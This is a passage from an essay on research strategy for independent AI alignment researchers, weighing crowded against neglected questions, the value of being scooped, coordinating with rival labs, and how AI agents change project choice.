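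One of these is how long the work takes. Suppose the crowded project needs three months and the neglected one a year. Suppose also that a two-week trial would expose eight in nine of the projects that would fail, so she could drop them early.

| | Crowded | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Months of work if she never stops early | 3 | 12 |
| Units per month of work | 2.8 | 0.7 |
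| Units per month, with a two-week trial first | 4.4 | 2.9 |

The trial helps the neglected project far more, because that project usually fails and would otherwise take a year to fail. Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows, recommends something similar in his guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He advises newcomers to work in sprints of one to two weeks after some initial practice, and to switch projects after each sprint unless the current one looks truly promising.

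The comparison also depends on how much of the expected delay comes from unlikely long waits. The four-year average might come from an 80% chance that someone else would answer the question in one year and a 20% chance that it would take 16. If she expects AI systems to take over this kind of research in two years, avoiding delay beyond that point is worth nothing. The expected delay that counts is then 1.2 years, so the neglected question's value falls to 2.4 units, while the crowded question's stays at 8.3. Short timelines can therefore make crowded questions the better choice, unless answering the neglected one is unusually valuable just before AI systems take over.

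### The case for avoiding crowded questions

Wentworth advises aiming for discoveries that nobody else is close to making. A reader who reviewed his *Leading The Parade* two years later said that whenever a crowded field looked tempting, they still pictured an obnoxious man banging a drum in front of a marching band.

Another reader imagined 100 researchers choosing among 100 problems ranked by how interesting they are. Someone who picks the top problem will probably find about five other people already working on it. If all six have an even chance of solving it, the chance that she succeeds and the other five fail is

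> 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

If nobody else is working on a second problem with the same odds, she has a 50% chance of making that difference there. If it matters only whether a problem gets solved, not when, she should prefer the second problem even if it is only a thirtieth as important. But if all 100 researchers reasoned this way without talking to one another, the top problem might have nobody working on it.

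The same reader once published a paper that seemed too odd for anyone else to have thought of. Two years later, somebody independently posted the same idea with the same figures. Two years is a fairly long lead, but the duplication suggests that researchers overestimate how unusual their ideas are.

By Clancy's reasoning, the longest delays would come from ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. A researcher can't choose questions for an importance that nobody can see yet, but she can look for places where she has reason to disagree with the field, such as an odd result that others have dismissed or experience from a previous job. Suppose one such question in 50 is worth 100 units a year, with a ten-year delay and a 50% chance of success. Picking one of these questions at random is then worth 10 units on average, a little more than either question above. That estimate depends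 almost entirely on the one-in-50 figure, which nobody has measured.

How researchers find their questions also affects how many rivals they have. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman warns that people who get their ideas from the literature run a high risk of being scooped, because researchers everywhere read the same papers and have similar ideas. He advises most people to start from a specific goal instead, preferably making something work for the first time. A person with an unusual goal runs into problems that other readers of the same papers don't have.

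Newcomers are particularly likely to take up a popular topic late. As Nanda points out, interpretability has fads that last about a year, and someone catching up on the literature may not realise that the field has moved on. In September 2025 he thought that small refinements of sparse autoencoders, including some he had worked on himself, were at the end of such a fad, and that the study of models that reason at length before answering was neglected. Those opinions are now a year old, and a question may not stay neglected for long after a well-known mentor publicly calls it that. Nanda also told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that interpretability as a whole was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

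Career rewards, however, can encourage a researcher to compete for a discovery that others would soon make. *Winner take all science* uses the structure of DNA as an example. If Watson and Crick had worked on something else, Pauling, Franklin or another scientist would soon have published the structure. But a Nobel Prize can go to at most three people, so a small difference in contribution can make an enormous difference in status. An independent researcher who needs her next grant may have good personal reasons to enter such a race even when her entry adds little for anyone else.

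### Why nobody has done it yet

A lack of competition may also mean that the question is a bad one. David MacIver's *Novelty Requires Explanation* (2018) argues that anyone with an interesting new result should be able to explain why nobody thought of it before. If many people had had years to find it, one of them probably would have. A good explanation therefore shows that few people were working on the problem, or that they had little time to find this answer. MacIver, who created the software-testing tool Hypothesis, thinks the first is often a bad sign, since people may be ignoring the problem because it is dull.

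A reader replied with the joke about two economists who see a $100 bill on the pavement and leave it there because, if it were real, someone would already have picked it up. MacIver asked the reader whether he had seen any $100 bills on the street recently.

MacIver's own work includes a more encouraging kind of neglect. He has made several discoveries about test-case reduction, which means shrinking an input that breaks a program to the smallest version that still breaks it. Programmers find this useful, but neither industry nor academia offers much reward for studying it. He guesses that he may have put in 1% to 5% of all the hours ever spent on it. He also thinks that only 100 to 200 people were working on the style of testing that Hypothesis uses, that its design had been possible for perhaps 20 years, and that slightly simpler versions fail so badly that most people would have given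 up.

He also mentions Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality, a statement in probability that mathematicians had tried to prove for over 50 years. Royen used technical results that few of those mathematicians were likely to know.

MacIver mainly wants to know whether a new result is likely to be right. Before she starts work, a researcher can also use his explanations to help estimate the delay.

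| Why nobody has done it | Her chance of success | Delay without her |
|---|---|---|
| Something it needs has only just appeared | Fairly good | Short, because others now have it too |
| It needs knowledge from a distant field | Good, if she has that knowledge | Long |
| Simple attempts fail badly | Low, unless she knows why they fail | Long |
| It is useful, but nobody gains by doing it | Ordinary | Long |
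| It is impossible or pointless | None, or none worth having | Irrelevant |

A recent prerequisite makes it easy to be first, but it is also one of Wentworth's two signs that someone else would have made the discovery anyway. Someone who wants to prevent a long delay should look for questions in the next three rows and check that they don't belong in the last row.

It can take years to tell those rows apart. One reader who answered johnswentworth's request for highly counterfactual discoveries suggested singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in books from 2009 and 2018. It studies models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. The reader knew of nobody else developing the same mathematics. Others disagreed about how much the theory explains. One considered it the first highly accurate account of why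 training tends to find some solutions rather than others, while another argued that it still doesn't explain why neural networks make good predictions on new data. Watanabe may have had no close rivals, but that isn't enough to show how valuable his theory is to alignment.

### The cost of everyone going their own way

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that alignment researchers already scatter too much. If each new researcher starts a new path, and colleagues can speed that person up only a little, recruiting more researchers does little to shorten the time to a solution. Suppose every path needs 20 years of one person's work. Ten people on ten paths would still need 20 years, whereas they would need two if they could divide the work on one path perfectly, but Soares argues that they mostly can't.

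A critic replied that more people exploring different paths should still find a good one sooner, until the field becomes crowded. The critic expected that in a crowded field, even very productive researchers would routinely discover that others had already looked at their ideas. From the outside, alignment seemed well short of that. By the same test, an independent researcher who is repeatedly scooped may be working in a corner of the field that already has enough people, even if alignment as a whole does not.

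Spreading out across topics also has drawbacks for individual researchers. A researcher with a new framework has to write her own software, and few people can spot her mistakes or use her results. MacIver finds that when he is the only one who cares about a topic, getting others interested in a new idea can be harder than having it. Nanda says novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. He thinks failing this way once or twice is a useful lesson, at least on short projects.

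A research direction can be neglected even if it isn't new. In a discussion of project selection, one researcher argued that some existing alignment agendas get so little good work that one person who runs experiments quickly and well could double it. The researcher admitted that working on these agendas makes sense only for someone who thinks they are promising. In that case, an independent researcher can have a large effect without a new idea, because the people who wrote the agenda don't have time to pursue most of it.

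Even in a crowded area, an independent researcher may be able to do the work better. Wentworth thinks success in business reflects counterfactual impact more closely than success in science, since a company has to outperform its competitors. Many people built home computers in the 1980s, and Apple's founders became famous for building better ones. If ten groups are rushing out tests for deception, the most valuable contribution may be an eleventh test that works on new models. Its value depends on how long the field would otherwise have relied on worse tests, which may be much longer than the time between the releases of the first ten.

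### Being scooped as evidence of skill

If a laboratory publishes the same result, the researcher loses some credit, though the citation penalty is smaller than scientists expect. She also gains evidence that she can do the job. Suppose a funder thinks that 20% of applicants can run a strong alignment project on their own. In five months, a strong applicant has a 30% chance of matching a result that a good laboratory team is about to publish, and a weaker one has a 5% chance. For an applicant who has done it, the funder's estimate should rise to

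> 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

If a new AI system had made the result easy, so that the chances were 50% and 40%, the estimate would rise only to 24%. The funder also needs to know that the applicant had the result before she read the laboratory's paper. A dated post or draft is enough to show this.

In an online discussion that began with a scooped project, someone who was reading applications from AI governance researchers took much the same view. They mainly wanted to know whether an applicant had successfully done relevant work before. Similar work coming out at the same time would count little against an applicant's work, provided there was no sign of plagiarism and the applicant had contributed something new. High-quality work by a single author was an especially strong signal. The recruiter thought that including a piece of work might do more harm than good if it wasn't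 rigorous enough, but probably not if it only lacked novelty. This is one person's practice in a neighbouring field, but the reasoning applies equally to alignment.

It helps much less if she has nothing to show. In that discussion, the scooped researcher had done only preparatory work, saw no way to add anything distinct, and had no mentor to ask. Fellowships often ask for previous research before they provide the mentorship that would help someone produce it. The recruiter suggested hackathons, short research sprints, and spending a couple of hours reading the literature and writing a detailed plan before asking an established researcher for comments. Nanda considers public research the best credential for a job, a doctorate or a mentor, whether it comes from a prestigious programme or an unknown independent researcher. A scooped researcher with a half-finished project should therefore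 probably write up what she has, including what failed.

Matching a laboratory's finding is also some evidence of her good judgement, since people with more information chose to spend staff time on the same question. *Two rules for good research taste* describes taste as judgement about which problems people can solve and which approaches will work. Repeated contact with reality makes researchers' taste converge, but extending the frontier usually requires them to diverge. A match is evidence that she has the judgement other researchers share, so a funder looking for someone to find what the laboratories are missing would want a different kind of result. The match could also reflect fashion rather than judgement if she and the laboratory had read the same popular paper.

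### What to do about a rival

The easiest precaution is to check whether somebody has already answered the question. Nanda calls repeating finished work a common mistake, and thinks researchers have less excuse for it now that language models can search the literature. But a search won't find projects that other groups haven't announced.

She could announce her plans before starting, in a short post that describes the question and the first experiment, so that anyone else working on it can get in touch. However, the post may give a faster group the idea or deter a better one. If she has a 30% chance of success and a rival has 50%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If her post persuades the rival to do something else, that chance falls to 30%. Adding an end date, such as "I plan to work on this until the end of May", limits the harm because others will know when they can take up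 the question without duplicating her work.

Once an independent researcher knows who her rival is, she can write to them. Two teams compared notes before publishing their October 2025 papers on inoculation prompting, and three researchers merged their proofs on unclonable encryption. Contact can prevent wasted experiments and lets each group cite the other. But it makes agreement between their results weaker evidence that the results are correct, and a rival who works at a laboratory may not be free to describe their own work in return. She should save a dated draft before writing to them, so that there is a record of what she already knew.

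If both groups want to continue, they can split the question. The researcher might test the method on a dozen small open models while the company tests it on its largest one. The June 2025 papers on emergent misalignment split the work in much this way, without any reported agreement. But a split takes time to negotiate, and each side then depends on the other to finish. If the company's managers cancel its half, she may have a careful study of small models without knowing whether the results apply to large ones. The groups also can't check each other's results unless they agree to repeat one central experiment.

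A scooped researcher often thinks first of publishing quickly. Releasing a correct answer one month earlier is worth 8.3 units on the crowded question above but only 1.7 on the neglected one, so a month of extra checking loses much less value where nobody is close behind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young safety researchers who publish their own work in step with the latest model releases. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to write. The article suggests that safety researchers may be creating new problems by avoiding academia's in this way. As a compromise, a researcher can post her main result promptly, list what she hasn't checked, and leave the stronger claims for a later version.

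Joining a team removes one rival and may bring a mentor. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made to the people he supervised, and says that his MATS fellows often publish at a top conference within months of entering the field. A mentor can also press a researcher to drop a project that isn't working. In exchange, the researcher gives up some choice of topic, and her own contribution may be small if the team would otherwise have filled her place with someone equally good.

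In *Leading The Parade*, Wentworth is scathing about people who join a big laboratory or take a doctorate to gain status that they plan to use for something important later. He suspects that many of them simply enjoy status, and doubts that a junior post brings enough status to change what an organisation does. His objection applies less to people who join to learn, or to use equipment that outsiders don't have.

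*Let's have more partial insiders* (2026) proposes that companies give some non-employees, called partial insiders, some of what employees have, such as access to a model's weights and activations, its training data, or the reward models used to train it. This would let independent researchers do experiments that only a company can do now. But the company decides who gets access and may attach conditions to what they publish, so a researcher who plans to criticise the company should settle those conditions before starting.

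### Work that laboratories have little reason or freedom to do

An independent researcher can avoid many rivals by choosing questions that a company's staff would struggle to pursue. One writer on outsiders' role in AI safety guesses that a responsible laboratory's own employees are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from its models, because they have more computing power and know which techniques the company already uses. Outsiders have an advantage where people need to trust that the work is independent. If a company tests its own model for dangerous abilities, critics may suspect it of hiding them to avoid regulation or exaggerating them for publicity. Employees who doubt their company's safety claims may have signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs and shares by speaking out.

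This writer's list of work for outsiders includes finding flaws in companies' arguments that a model is safe, demonstrating dangerous capabilities, and writing independent risk reports. If an outsider didn't do this work, it would probably be delayed a long time, since an employee who wanted to do it might never get permission. But each year gained may bring little benefit, because a company can ignore the criticism, and an outsider may spend months on a flaw that staff already know about and have fixed. The work may also hurt her chances of getting a job or model access from that company later.

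Some proposals fit this description less well. *Outsiders should focus on specs/constitutions (among other things)*, from May 2026, recommends work on the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. A critic objected that this avoids the difficult parts of alignment. The author added "among other things" to the title, but maintained that such documents can reduce the risk of catastrophe from a particular model and help people use it for safety research. Companies already write these documents and have commercial reasons to improve them, so an outsider who only drafts better rules has many competitors. She would have fewer if she studied whose interests the rules neglect, or whether models follow them.

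Independent researchers need not rule out a topic because a company is interested in it. One participant in a discussion of whether outside groups should try to automate alignment research when Anthropic was already doing so pointed out that few people ask this about interpretability or model testing, which several organisations outside the laboratories work on. A laboratory's work on a topic might justify somewhat fewer outside groups, but hardly none. Outside work can also reach every company, whereas a company may keep some of its results to itself.

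### How AI agents change the choice

Automated researchers do best on problems that already have good benchmarks, and those are often the crowded ones. If a company can set agents to work on the crowded question above and have an answer a week after the researcher does, her two-month lead becomes one week. Even if her own agents raise her chance of success from 50% to 90%, the question is now worth only

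> 100 × 1/52 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 units

The neglected question may become more valuable. If agents double her chance of answering it to 20%, its value doubles to 16 units. Other people using agents could also answer it sooner, but even if that cut the delay from four years to one, the question would still be worth 4 units. Somebody has to think of the question before giving it to an agent, and faster experiments don't speed that up.

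One reader of *Tips for empirical alignment research*, which emphasises getting ideas to work quickly, thought that speed mattered less now that anyone with an AI agent can run many experiments on an idea, and that the hard part had become keeping a project on course and understanding its results. An independent researcher with a few hundred dollars of computing time can compete at that better than she ever could on the number of experiments. Companies still have an advantage if they give their own staff stronger models than they sell to the public.

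Agents can also shorten the two-week trial. Before the researcher commits a year to a neglected question, she can spend a weekend having an agent attempt it, then read the results closely enough to see where it went wrong. If the agent fails for a reason she understands and knows how to fix, she has some evidence that the question is hard for others but possible for her. If it gets most of the way by itself, anyone who thought to ask could get a similar result, so she should check the result, publish it and choose something harder for the year.
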